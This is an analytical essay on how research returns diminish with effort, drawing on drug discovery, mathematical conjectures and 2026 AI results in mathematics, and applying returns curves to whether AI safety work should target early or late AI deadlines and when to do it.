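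Under logarithmic returns, exponentially growing spending would produce steady output (own calculation). A hundredfold rise over 60 years is ln 100/60, or 7.7% a year, so spending doubled about every nine years. After a long period of such growth, cumulative spending doubles at the same pace. At 25 approvals a year, each doubling of cumulative spending brought about 225 drugs. Even if approvals drifted from 20 to 30 a year over the period, spending rose 150-fold and the steepness is ln 100/ln 150, or 0.92. A drift from 30 down to 20 gives 1.10.

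The trend broke around 2010, after which approvals roughly doubled and productivity rose modestly. Scannell attributes part of the change to genetic methods that match a disease mechanism to the patients who have it. These methods make rare diseases easier to work on, but each new drug then has fewer eligible patients, so a count of approvals overstates the benefit.

It is less clear that the curve shows research getting harder. In Scannell's account, the most important cause of the decline is probably the growing stock of cheap generic drugs. Once the patent on a good antidepressant runs out, a new one must beat an effective, cheap drug, so companies move to diseases with poorer prospects. This does reduce the value of further work. But Scannell also says the industry's profits grew for decades and helped pay for rising research costs. If companies spent more partly because they could afford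 to, we can't tell from the record how many drugs they would have found with half the money, which is what a funder would use a returns curve to estimate.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found falling research productivity in many other areas. In their best-known example, doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They measure research output as a percentage improvement, so a doubling counts the same whether it adds a thousand transistors or a billion.

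The shape of the curve depends on this choice of measure (own calculation). Density doubled about every two years, which is growth of 35% a year ((ln 2)/2). The number of researchers rose 18-fold over roughly 40 years, or 7% a year ((ln 18)/40). If output is counted in doublings, it was steady while effort grew exponentially, so returns were logarithmic and the steepness was 1. If output is counted in transistors, density rose as effort to the power 35/7, or 5, so the steepness was 1 − 5 = −4 and each researcher-year added more transistor density than the one before.

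For drugs, changing the measure has the opposite effect. Suppose there were 250 useful drugs in 1950 (an invented figure) and 25 more arrived each year, making 1,750 by 2010. Spending rose 100-fold over that period, so the percentage gain per dollar fell by 100 × 1,750/250, or 700-fold. The steepness is then ln 700/ln 100, or 1.4, instead of 1.

The right measure depends on the purpose. A new drug benefits a patient regardless of how many other drugs exist, unless those drugs treat the same illness. For existential risk, the relevant output is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe. If every doubling of research halved that chance, the number of halvings would grow logarithmically with research, but the marginal reduction in risk would have a steepness of 2. Data on percentage improvements are therefore of little use for deciding when to work on a risk until they are converted into reductions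 in that risk.

### What AI solved in 2026

In 2026, AI companies came close to suddenly multiplying the effort on hundreds of open problems, an experiment nobody could run until recently.

In January, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro obtained proofs of several Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says these problems are generally considered relatively easy, and one had appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May, an OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946 and mathematicians had generally believed. On 1 August, OpenAI released results on ten more open problems, each with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

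A far larger release followed in October. The model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), and the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 sets of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, and that 42% had complete Lean proofs. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro "thinking", according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

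Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17 million lines of code the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

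The progression from obscure questions to the most famous one fits the easiest-first rule but doesn't test it cleanly, because the models improved during the year and companies spent more on each problem. Early success counts were also hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's first study reported 13 results from 700 problems labelled open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that this isn't a success rate for proofs, since most of the 13 were forgotten solutions the system had found in the literature, and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open.

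The year does show that a calendar half-life predicts poorly when effort jumps. The effort-based version of the conjecture data handles such jumps better. With α = 0.2, solving half of the open conjectures takes 2^(1/0.2), or 32, times the cumulative effort to date, however quickly that effort arrives. OpenAI's full solutions come to 0.63 × 372/4,000, or 5.9%, of the problems it tried. On the same curve, solving that share would take a rise of about 35% in cumulative effort (own calculation: 0.941^(−1/0.2) = 1.35). This is only a rough estimate, because nobody knows how these problems compare with the conjectures on Wikipedia.

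It also raises a problem with units. Leech and colleagues put the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, which can't be 35% of the money mathematicians had spent on these problems. A returns curve measured in dollars shifts abruptly when a new kind of labour appears, and one measured in researcher-years requires a way to convert machine work into human work.

Effort varied widely even among machine solutions. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, according to *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, some 290,000 times the three hours behind an average October result (own calculation, which treats the two kinds of hour as equal). So the difficulties of problems solved within a few months spanned about five factors of ten. For log-uniform beliefs to be right, difficulties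 must have a wide spread like this, and each factor of ten must also hold a similar share of problems. No counts of problems by factor of ten have been published.

The Riemann proof also makes it unclear what counts as effort on a problem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) relays Quanta's account of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. It also reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Mathematicians did much of that earlier work for other reasons. Counting it would mean that cumulative effort on the hypothesis grew with the whole of number theory, while a few months of work were enough if it is left out.

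A large partial result on the hypothesis also came first, and it would have had no value under the threshold model. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's release had included a proof that ruled out a quarter of the region where counterexamples might lie. Leech and colleagues observe that, as a result, many other theorems no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

### How the share solved grows with more attempts

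Controlled experiments with a fixed model avoid some of these problems. In the 2025 experiments on repeated attempts, average failure rates mostly fell as a power law. Two studies from 2026 extend this work to research mathematics and record the costs.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 open conjectures for their interest and apparent difficulty and gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. Further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, brought its total to five. All attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

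Under constant returns, eleven times the money should have produced about 22 solutions. Instead, the number of problems solved rose by three over about 3.5 doublings of the money (log₂ 11), or a little less than one per doubling (own calculation). Two totals are too few to establish a curve, the extra attempts weren't systematic, and some of the money went on solving the same problems again.

The results for individual conjectures are more informative.

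| Erdős problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 14/192, or 7%, and the probability of 172 straight failures on the other 56 conjectures would be about two in a million (own calculation). The conjectures therefore differ greatly in difficulty for this model. On any one conjecture, luck changed the cost of success by at most a factor of six. The budget limits hide some of this variation, since an unlucky run counts as a failure, but the pattern supports Cotton-Barratt's expectation that luck matters less than the unknown threshold.

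The experiment also shows how badly experts can judge difficulty. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős database and had no part in the study of chips, picked these problems because they seemed the most difficult and interesting ones left. The model solved two of them on every attempt for less than $300, but never solved most of them. The oldest, from 1931, cost $405 to refute. This is direct evidence for the premise of the argument from ignorance, at least when the solver is an unfamiliar kind of machine.

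Moalla and colleagues, working at Meta, measured the effect of budget more closely. Their program, h1, lets a model write a proof in Lean, read the error messages and keep revising until it succeeds or the budget runs out. One test set is a random sample of 100 research conjectures with known solutions. The last two columns are this report's own calculations and treat every dollar figure as a limit per problem.

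| Model | Solved at a low budget | Solved at a higher budget | Extra problems per doubling | Share of the remainder solved per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50 at $0.30 | 64 at $4.89 | 3.5 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66 at $25 | 73 at $150 | 2.7 | 9% |

For the first model, the budget rises by a factor of 16.3, or 4.0 doublings, and the number unsolved falls from 50 to 36. This gives an α of ln(50/36)/ln 16.3, or 0.12, and for the second model α is 0.13. Both are close to the 0.13 that the conjecture data give with Rescher's growth rate. The agreement may be a coincidence, since each estimate depends on two points. The sample also leaves out problems that people haven't solved. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 targets listed as open, it settled only eight.

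In their comparison on five open Erdős problems, a single long attempt reached a success rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, while groups of three separate attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. A model that continues can use what it learned from a failed approach, but it loses that knowledge if it starts again. At larger budgets, however, repeated attempts reached higher success rates. A returns curve that measures cumulative effort by total spending ignores whether work continues or restarts, which could matter for a research field that keeps restarting with new people.

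Both experiments can describe either a field or a single problem. The share of a collection that a model solves is the collection's ex post returns curve if the problems are equally valuable. That share is also the ex ante chance of solving one problem drawn at random from it. This chance applies to a new problem only if that problem resembles those in the collection.

### From mathematics and medicine to AI safety

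According to Bergal, the conjecture study is relevant to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI are like mathematical ones. The conjecture curve is the nearest precedent if making advanced AI safe depends on one theoretical discovery, but drug discovery is closer if it depends on many useful techniques. The historical estimates of steepness from both records are mostly between 0.9 and 1.6, so they give little support to constant returns or to a steepness of 2, provided that solutions count equally and effort on conjectures has grown by at least 1% a year.

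Mathematicians can tell whether a proof is correct, and Lean can now do so automatically, but no comparable check exists for a claim that a powerful AI system will behave well in an untested situation. Drug research has long faced this difficulty. Scannell argues that the predictive validity of a laboratory model, meaning how closely its ranking of treatments matches the ranking from trials in patients, generally matters more than testing tens or even hundreds of times as many candidates. Researchers found good drugs for diseases with good laboratory models, then moved on to diseases whose models predict poorly. Safety research could likewise progress quickly on failures that are easy to reproduce and slowly on the rest. In that case, returns over the whole field would diminish faster than the early years suggest.

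Conjectures also come with a precise statement. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder. Even translating a known question into formal code can introduce errors. The Poincaré conjecture was proved in the early 2000s, but h1 disproved a formal version of it because whoever wrote the code had left out a hypothesis. Much of the early work on AI safety consists of deciding what to solve, and none of these datasets includes that stage.

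The biggest practical question is whether to extrapolate from mathematics by time or by effort. Applying the 117-year half-life to a safety problem gives a 1 − 2^(−15/117), or 8.5%, chance of a solution within 15 years. But a young field can grow much faster than mathematics. If cumulative effort doubles every three years (an invented rate), it doubles five times in 15 years, and α = 0.2 gives a chance of 1 − 2^(−0.2 × 5), or 50% (own calculation). The same historical data support both figures, but the events of 2026 favour the one based on effort.

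## Whether to prepare for an early or a late deadline

In his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt considered two scenarios. People first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years in the early scenario, and in 20 to 70 years in the late one. He left out longer waits because current work would probably matter less for them. Nearly everyone at the time thought the late scenario was much more likely, and he wanted to know whether that was enough reason to prepare for it rather than the early one.

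The two scenarios call for different work. In the discussion under his announcement post, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt suggested that people preparing for early AI might study the designs most likely to produce it, work on ways to contain it, or assemble good data sets of human values in case an AI could learn them. He thought all of these were worth trying, even though they could turn out to be useless. People preparing for late AI could instead encourage others to consider careers in the field, which might take decades to produce results.

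### The direct-work model

An extra researcher-year aimed at a scenario X helps only if X happens and the extra work makes the difference between failure and success. If p(X) is the probability of the scenario and m(X) is the chance that the extra work solves the problem in it, then

value of the extra work = p(X) × m(X).

Under logarithmic returns, m(X) is proportional to 1/r(X), where r(X) is the total effort the problem will receive before its deadline. Cotton-Barratt also included a relevance factor, n(X), because nearsightedness makes some of today's work miss its target. This gives m(X) ∝ n(X)/r(X). Dividing the early scenario (S, for "soon") by the late one (L) gives

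value(S)/value(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

He collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people estimated the probability ratio after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other ratios without a discussion. The last row belongs to his second model.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late: p(S)/p(L) | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
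| Relevance of today's work, early to late: n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort by the deadline, late to early: r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past effort, late to early: h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the ratio is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. An extra researcher-year spent preparing for early AI is worth about three times as much as one spent preparing for late AI, even though early AI is less than a quarter as likely.

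### The growth model

The direct-work model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt thought this assumption particularly questionable, so he built a second model at the opposite extreme. In this model, the work on each problem grows exponentially, and the growth comes entirely from the work and attention the problem has already received. If someone raises the past work on a problem by 1%, the total at the deadline will also be 1% higher.

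Let h(X) be the past work on problem X. One more researcher-year raises it by the fraction 1/h(X), and so raises the eventual total by the same fraction. Under logarithmic returns, a given percentage increase adds the same chance of success whatever the total is, so the totals drop out:

value(S)/value(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

The late scenario now comes out ahead by about half. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He noted that assuming steady exponential growth until the deadline favours the late scenario and is probably unrealistic, since attention to a problem may level off.

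He concluded that neither scenario beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and that work on late AI is useful mainly for the further work it attracts. He also asked which way people would err without a model. People like close, concrete problems, which favours early scenarios, but they hate looking silly, and someone who spends twenty years preparing for early AI will probably look silly afterwards. He thought the second effect might be stronger, which fit the models' weak support for more early-focused work.

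### What happens with other returns curves

Both models extend easily to a marginal return proportional to r^(−s) (own calculation). In the direct-work model, the effort ratio acquires the exponent s:

direct: value(S)/value(L) = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10^s = 0.33 × 10^s

In the growth model, an extra researcher-year today adds r/h researcher-years by the deadline, and each of those is worth r^(−s). The product is r^(1−s)/h, so

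growth: value(S)/value(L) = 0.22 × 3 × 10^(s−1) = 0.66 × 10^(s−1).

| Steepness (s) | Direct-work model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant returns) | 0.33 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 33 | 6.6 |
| Break-even steepness | 0.48 | 1.18 |

The two models give different answers only when the steepness is between 0.48 and 1.18, a range that includes the logarithmic curve. The historical estimates from mathematics and drug discovery were mostly between 0.9 and 1.6. Over that range, the direct-work ratio runs from 2.6 to 13, so that model's support for early work is fairly secure. The growth model's support for late work is not, because its ratio runs from 0.52 to 2.6 and so crosses 1. Cotton-Barratt's warning that the results depend heavily on the logarithmic assumption therefore applies mainly to the growth model.

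The growth model is so sensitive because a proportional boost is worth the same at every deadline only if returns are logarithmic. A small proportional boost δ adds δE effort, and each unit is worth f(E), so the gain is δE × f(E). This is constant only if f(E) is proportional to 1/E. When total effort is ten times larger, the same percentage boost is worth about 3.2 times as much with s = 0.5, and a tenth as much with s = 2.

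A second assumption, that early and late AI pose equally hard problems, is easy to overlook when returns are logarithmic. Suppose every possible difficulty of the late problem is three times as large. Under a log-uniform belief, the density at a given level of effort doesn't change, as long as that level stays inside the range. Under other power laws, the late marginal return changes by a factor of 3^(s−1). The direct-work ratio would then fall from 33 to 11 for s = 2, and rise from 1.04 to 1.8 for s = 0.5 (own calculation). The width of the range has a small effect even in the logarithmic case. In Cotton-Barratt's example, one problem's difficulty is spread over six orders of magnitude and another's over three, which changes the ratio by a factor of two.

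### The curve and the other inputs

The five estimates of total effort range from 1.4 to 30. The next table shows the direct-work model's results for each estimate, with the other two inputs at their medians (own calculation).

| Late effort relative to early effort | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | Break-even steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 0.69 |
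| 10 | 1.04 | 3.3 | 10.4 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 30 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 9.9 | 54 | 0.33 |

In the logarithmic column, the ratio varies by a factor of 21 across the estimates of total effort. In the row for the median estimate, it varies by a factor of 10 across the curves. The choice of curve is therefore about as important as the disagreement over total effort, but it rarely changes which scenario is favoured. Someone who expects a ratio of 5 or more should favour early work at any steepness above 0.69, and someone who expects 1.4 should favour late work at any plausible steepness. The probability estimates also matter, since the highest is 10 times the lowest. Cotton-Barratt found that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion, and recommended more work on the estimates.

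Using a median for total effort also overstates the case for early work. As Cotton-Barratt pointed out, the value of an extra researcher-year depends on the average of 1/r, which is determined mostly by possible futures with little effort. If the late total is equally likely to be 3 or 30 times the early one, the average of 1/3 and 1/30 is 0.183, the same as if the ratio were known to be 5.5. The early advantage is then 0.33/0.183, or 1.8, instead of about 3. The chance that the field will be small at a late deadline matters more when the curve is steeper. With s = 2, the early advantage is 5.9 instead of about 30 (own calculation).

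The field could be small if the deadline is late, because much of the money for AI safety comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading companies will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person who commented on a draft reported that Claude estimated 10%, and would have guessed higher. Chen thinks such a crash would probably also mean that self-improving AI is less imminent. If so, safety funding is more likely to have collapsed in futures with a late deadline than in those with an early one, and simply extrapolating the field's growth would overstate the late total.

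### Timelines in 2026

The probability ratio has changed more than anything else since 2015. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports one of the longest current forecasts. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If they do, the expert gives a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Interpolating gives about 41% within 20 years and at most 59% in the following 50, a ratio of about 0.7. Ord's median is 2038, and he puts 10% of his probability more than a century away. That leaves at least 50% within 20 years and at most 40% in the following 50, a ratio of at least 1.25 (own calculations). If the other medians still held, even a ratio of 0.7 would raise the direct-work ratio to about 10 and the growth ratio to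 2.1, and both models would favour preparing for early AI.

But a 20-year line no longer usefully separates early deadlines from late ones, and Cotton-Barratt said readers could move it. The main disagreement now is between forecasters who expect transformative AI within a year or two and those who expect it a decade or more from now. As of February 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

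The AI Futures Project's forecasts are much earlier and have changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, gave only slightly earlier dates. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably become able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

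They made the change mainly because the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

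These forecasts concern different milestones, and 80,000 Hours considers none of the groups it reviewed especially reliable. But the recent record counts against the forecasts with the latest dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

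### How fast the safety field is growing

About 600 people worked full-time at technical AI safety organisations in 2025, and about 500 more worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical approaches. The technical staff had grown by roughly 21% a year since 2010. These counts miss many university researchers who work on safety under another name, but the comparison between deadlines depends on the growth rate, not on the absolute size. If effort keeps growing at rate g, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so

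r(L)/r(S) = (1 + g)^(years between the deadlines).

Forethought's note on short timelines compares deadlines at the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If the field grows 21% a year, it will have done 4.6 times as much work by 2035 as by 2027 (1.21^8), and 31 times as much by 2045 (1.21^18). If it stopped growing in 2035, the 2045 figure would be about 13. At 10% growth, the figures are 2.1 for 2035 and 5.6 for 2045 (own calculations).

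In the direct-work model, if only two deadlines are possible and today's work is equally relevant to both, the earlier one deserves priority when its probability exceeds the break-even value of 1/(1 + (r(L)/r(S))^s).

| Steepness | Share needed by 2027, against 2035 | Share needed by 2027, against 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 15% |
| 1 | 18% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 0.6% |

Someone who gives 2027 a 35% chance, the bottom of Lifland and colleagues' range, should prepare for 2027, because 35% is above every figure in the table. Someone who gives it a 10% chance should prepare for 2035 if they think returns are logarithmic, but for 2027 if they think the steepness is 1.5.

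For a full distribution of deadlines, the same calculation weights each one by its probability times r^(−s). Ord gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. A rough version of his beliefs puts 20% on 2029, 30% on 2035 and 40% on 2050, leaving out the 10% more than a century away. At 21% growth and with logarithmic returns (s = 1), the earliest deadline accounts for 66% of the value of an extra researcher-year. This share falls to 47% with s = 0.5 and 22% with constant returns (s = 0) (own calculation).

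Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to have its effect. He estimates that a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time leaves the book with 80% of its naive value. This estimate assumes that success is equally valuable at every later deadline. Under logarithmic returns, that assumption is right if the book gives the field a proportional boost, for example by recruiting people who recruit others. If the book only contributes a fixed amount of research, it loses about two thirds of its value by missing the early deadline. Ord does say that direct work now gets an extra multiplier because AI safety is currently neglected, which is sometimes a larger effect than the risk of finishing too late.

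A very near deadline also changes the relevance ratio. In most of the 2015 estimates, work done at the time was at least as relevant to early AI as to late AI, because the form of early AI was easier to foresee. But a project that takes two years has no relevance to a deadline one year away. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and argues that most people doing non-technical safety work are pursuing plans unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. He wants them to press AI companies or the California government for a pause or a much slower pace of development.

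Cotton-Barratt's models treat the deadline as fixed, so they don't cover work to delay it, but we can still use the returns curve to estimate the value of that work. If research effort grows by 21% a year, a one-year delay raises cumulative effort by 21%. In the earlier example, where difficulty is log-uniform between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, this adds ln(1.21)/9.21, or 2.1 percentage points, to the chance of success, whenever the delay happens (own calculation).

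### The case against favouring short timelines

In their January 2026 note for Forethought, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare the leverage of work on short and long timelines, meaning how much impact the work has if that scenario happens. Their deadline is the full automation of AI research, and they set aside how likely each date is. They accept that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover, but argue that people who conclude from this that work on short timelines has more leverage leave out several considerations on the other side.

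One of these considerations is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of a near-best future if there is no takeover by multiplying four probabilities: that a tiny group doesn't seize nearly all power, that no other catastrophe does lasting damage, that people with good enough values have influence, and that those people don't go wrong when reflecting on their values or bargaining with others.

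| Estimate by | 2027 deadline | 2035 deadline | 2045 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The main factor lowering the figure for 2027 is extreme concentration of power, and for 2045 it is the growing influence of authoritarian governments such as China's. Taylor's 2045 entry seems to contain an error, since her four probabilities (75%, 95%, 55% and 40%) multiply to 0.16. On the published figures, averting a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 for Taylor, and 1.54 times as much for MacAskill. Both warn that they could easily have reached the opposite ranking on another day.

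These factors are small compared with the effect of neglect. At 21% growth, an early researcher-year raises the chance of success 4.6^s times as much as a late one, where s is the steepness. This exceeds 1.29 if s is above 0.17, and 1.54 if s is above 0.28 (own calculation). MacAskill and Taylor likewise find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on shorter timelines, though they rely on judgement rather than a returns curve.

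They advise funders, by contrast, to prepare for a deadline closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully before 2027, given the time new projects and researchers need to get going. With a later deadline, funders may also have a long period in which they can pay for human-level AI researchers, whose numbers can grow much faster than a human workforce. This argument concerns how much money people can turn into useful work by a given date, and it holds for any returns curve. The estimates of the future's value don't depend on the curve either, nor does the claim that takeover is less likely on long timelines because AI capabilities would probably rise more slowly.

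Another of their considerations does depend on the curve. Longer timelines give the safety community more time to build up money, people and knowledge, and MacAskill and Taylor cite past growth of 10–25% a year in the effective altruism community. But if everyone else working on the problem grows at the same rate, the community ends up with the same share of a larger total. Under logarithmic returns (s = 1), a given share achieves the same whatever the total, so growth favours the later deadline only if the community expects to grow faster than the rest of the field. If both grow at 21% a year, the community's resources would achieve 2.1 times as much by a 2035 deadline as by a 2027 one if s = 0.5, and less than half as much if s = 1.5 (own calculation).

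MacAskill and Taylor separately consider work to improve the future if there is no takeover, such as preventing a coup carried out with AI. This work is useful only if humanity avoids a takeover, which they think is more likely on longer timelines. They can't tell whether the opportunities for it get better or worse with time, because strategic understanding should improve while the safety community's influence over the leading AI projects may decline. They tentatively recommend focusing on deadlines around 2045. The returns curve doesn't affect the argument about survival, but it does affect the size of the opportunities, since this kind of work is also likely to become less neglected.

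Work aimed at one deadline can still help if another arrives. MacAskill and Taylor note that research for short timelines builds a community that can go on to other problems. Let t be the fraction of early-focused work's late-scenario value that survives if AI comes late, and u the fraction of late-focused work's early-scenario value that survives if AI comes early. Early-focused work is then worth value(S) + t × value(L), and late-focused work is worth value(L) + u × value(S), so early-focused work is better when

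value(S)/value(L) > (1 − t)/(1 − u).

If half of the early-focused work carries over but only a fifth of the late-focused work does, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.5/0.8, or 0.63 (own calculation). Even the growth model's 0.66 from 2015 would then be just above the threshold, which favours preparing for the early deadline.

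## Whether to work now or later when the deadline is uncertain

Someone who has chosen a deadline to prepare for still has to decide when to do the work. If everyone knows the deadline and only the total effort by then matters, the timing makes no difference, whatever the returns curve, because early and late work are added to the same total of other people's work. In that case, diminishing returns are no reason to start now, even though the field is still small and an extra researcher-year seems to count for more.

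Cotton-Barratt nevertheless argued in a 2015 report that people should prefer earlier work, other things equal, because they don't know when they will have to face a risk, the returns to extra work diminish, and more people will probably work on the risk later. A simple formula shows how these three reasons are related.

### The premium on early work

The derivation is this report's own. Suppose the deadline has the same chance q of arriving each year, provided it hasn't arrived already, and cumulative effort grows at rate g. The probability that it arrives T years from now is then proportional to e^(−qT). Effort will have grown by a factor of e^(gT), so the marginal return at that deadline is proportional to e^(−sgT). Work done t years from now helps only with deadlines later than t. Adding up over those deadlines gives

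value of work done at t ∝ ∫ from t to ∞ of e^(−(q + sg)T) dT ∝ e^(−(q + sg)t).

Each year of delay therefore costs q + sg of the work's value. If people also come to understand the problem better, so that a year of work becomes more useful at rate d, then

value of work now / value of work τ years later = e^((q + sg − d)τ).

The next table leaves out foresight (d = 0) and uses q = 5% and g = 20%. These values of q and g are realistic, since Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years implies a q of 4.5%, and the technical safety field has grown by about 21% a year.

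| Steepness (s) | Yearly loss from delay | Work now relative to work in five years | Share of today's value that comes from deadlines within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.3 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 2.1 | 53% |
| 1 | 25% | 3.5 | 71% |
| 2 | 45% | 9.5 | 89% |

The last column shows where the premium comes from. If the deadline is more than five years away, work now and work in five years are equally useful, so the whole difference comes from earlier deadlines, which the delayed work misses. These have only a 22% probability, but under logarithmic returns they account for 71% of the value of today's work, because the field will still be small if the deadline comes that early. Cotton-Barratt's first reason is q, and the other two are s and g. Because s and g are multiplied together, neither diminishing returns nor growth in the field adds anything without the other.

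This result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant yearly chance. If the deadline is certain to fall between 25 and 35 years from now, waiting five years loses no value on any curve, because no deadline can arrive in the meantime. With the rough version of Ord's beliefs from the previous section (deadlines in 2029, 2035 and 2050), moving work from 2027 to 2028 also loses no value. Work moved to 2030 misses the 2029 deadline, which accounts for 66% of the value under logarithmic returns, so work in 2027 is worth 2.9 times as much as work in 2030 (1/0.34). With constant returns, it is worth 1.3 times as much (own calculations).

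For people with very short timelines, the returns curve hardly affects the decision. If the yearly chance of a deadline is constant and the odds of one within two years are even, q is 35%. Even with constant returns, foresight would then have to improve by more than 35% a year to justify waiting.

### How much better foresight is worth

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He put most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away. A tenfold loss over 35 years is (ln 10)/35, or 6.6% a year, and over 25 years it is 9.2% a year (own calculation). As a rough estimate of the benefit of waiting, d is therefore about 7–9% a year.

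At 8%, the premiums in the table fall from 1.3 to 0.9, 2.1 to 1.4, 3.5 to 2.3 and 9.5 to 6.4. Working now is still better unless the steepness is below (d − q)/g, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Nearsightedness of this size therefore reverses the conclusion only if returns are nearly constant.

Ord's tenfold figure includes nearsightedness, the possibility that researchers would address the wrong risk or use the wrong approach, but also the possibility that others would have done the work anyway or that later tools would make it easier. The growth term sg already partly accounts for others doing the work, so using the full 7–9% counts some of that loss twice. Better tools are a reason to wait, but they depend largely on AI progress and could arrive suddenly instead of at a steady yearly rate.

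For the spending model discussed below, Cook separately guessed that 1–30% of the research on large language models would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. That is a loss of 4–16% a year between 2022 and 2050 (own calculation, using 28 years, whereas Cook and Corlouer divide by 38). They chose 3% for the model, with a 90% range of 1–20%. The two estimates broadly agree, but both are one person's judgement.

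There is a further complication, which can make nearsightedness irrelevant to the decision. Ord describes it as a matter of distance from the threat. Suppose work loses relevance at rate δ for every year between the work and the deadline. With a constant yearly chance of a deadline, the value of work done at t becomes (own calculation)

e^(δt) × ∫ from t to ∞ of e^(−(q + sg + δ)T) dT = e^(−(q + sg)t) / (q + sg + δ).

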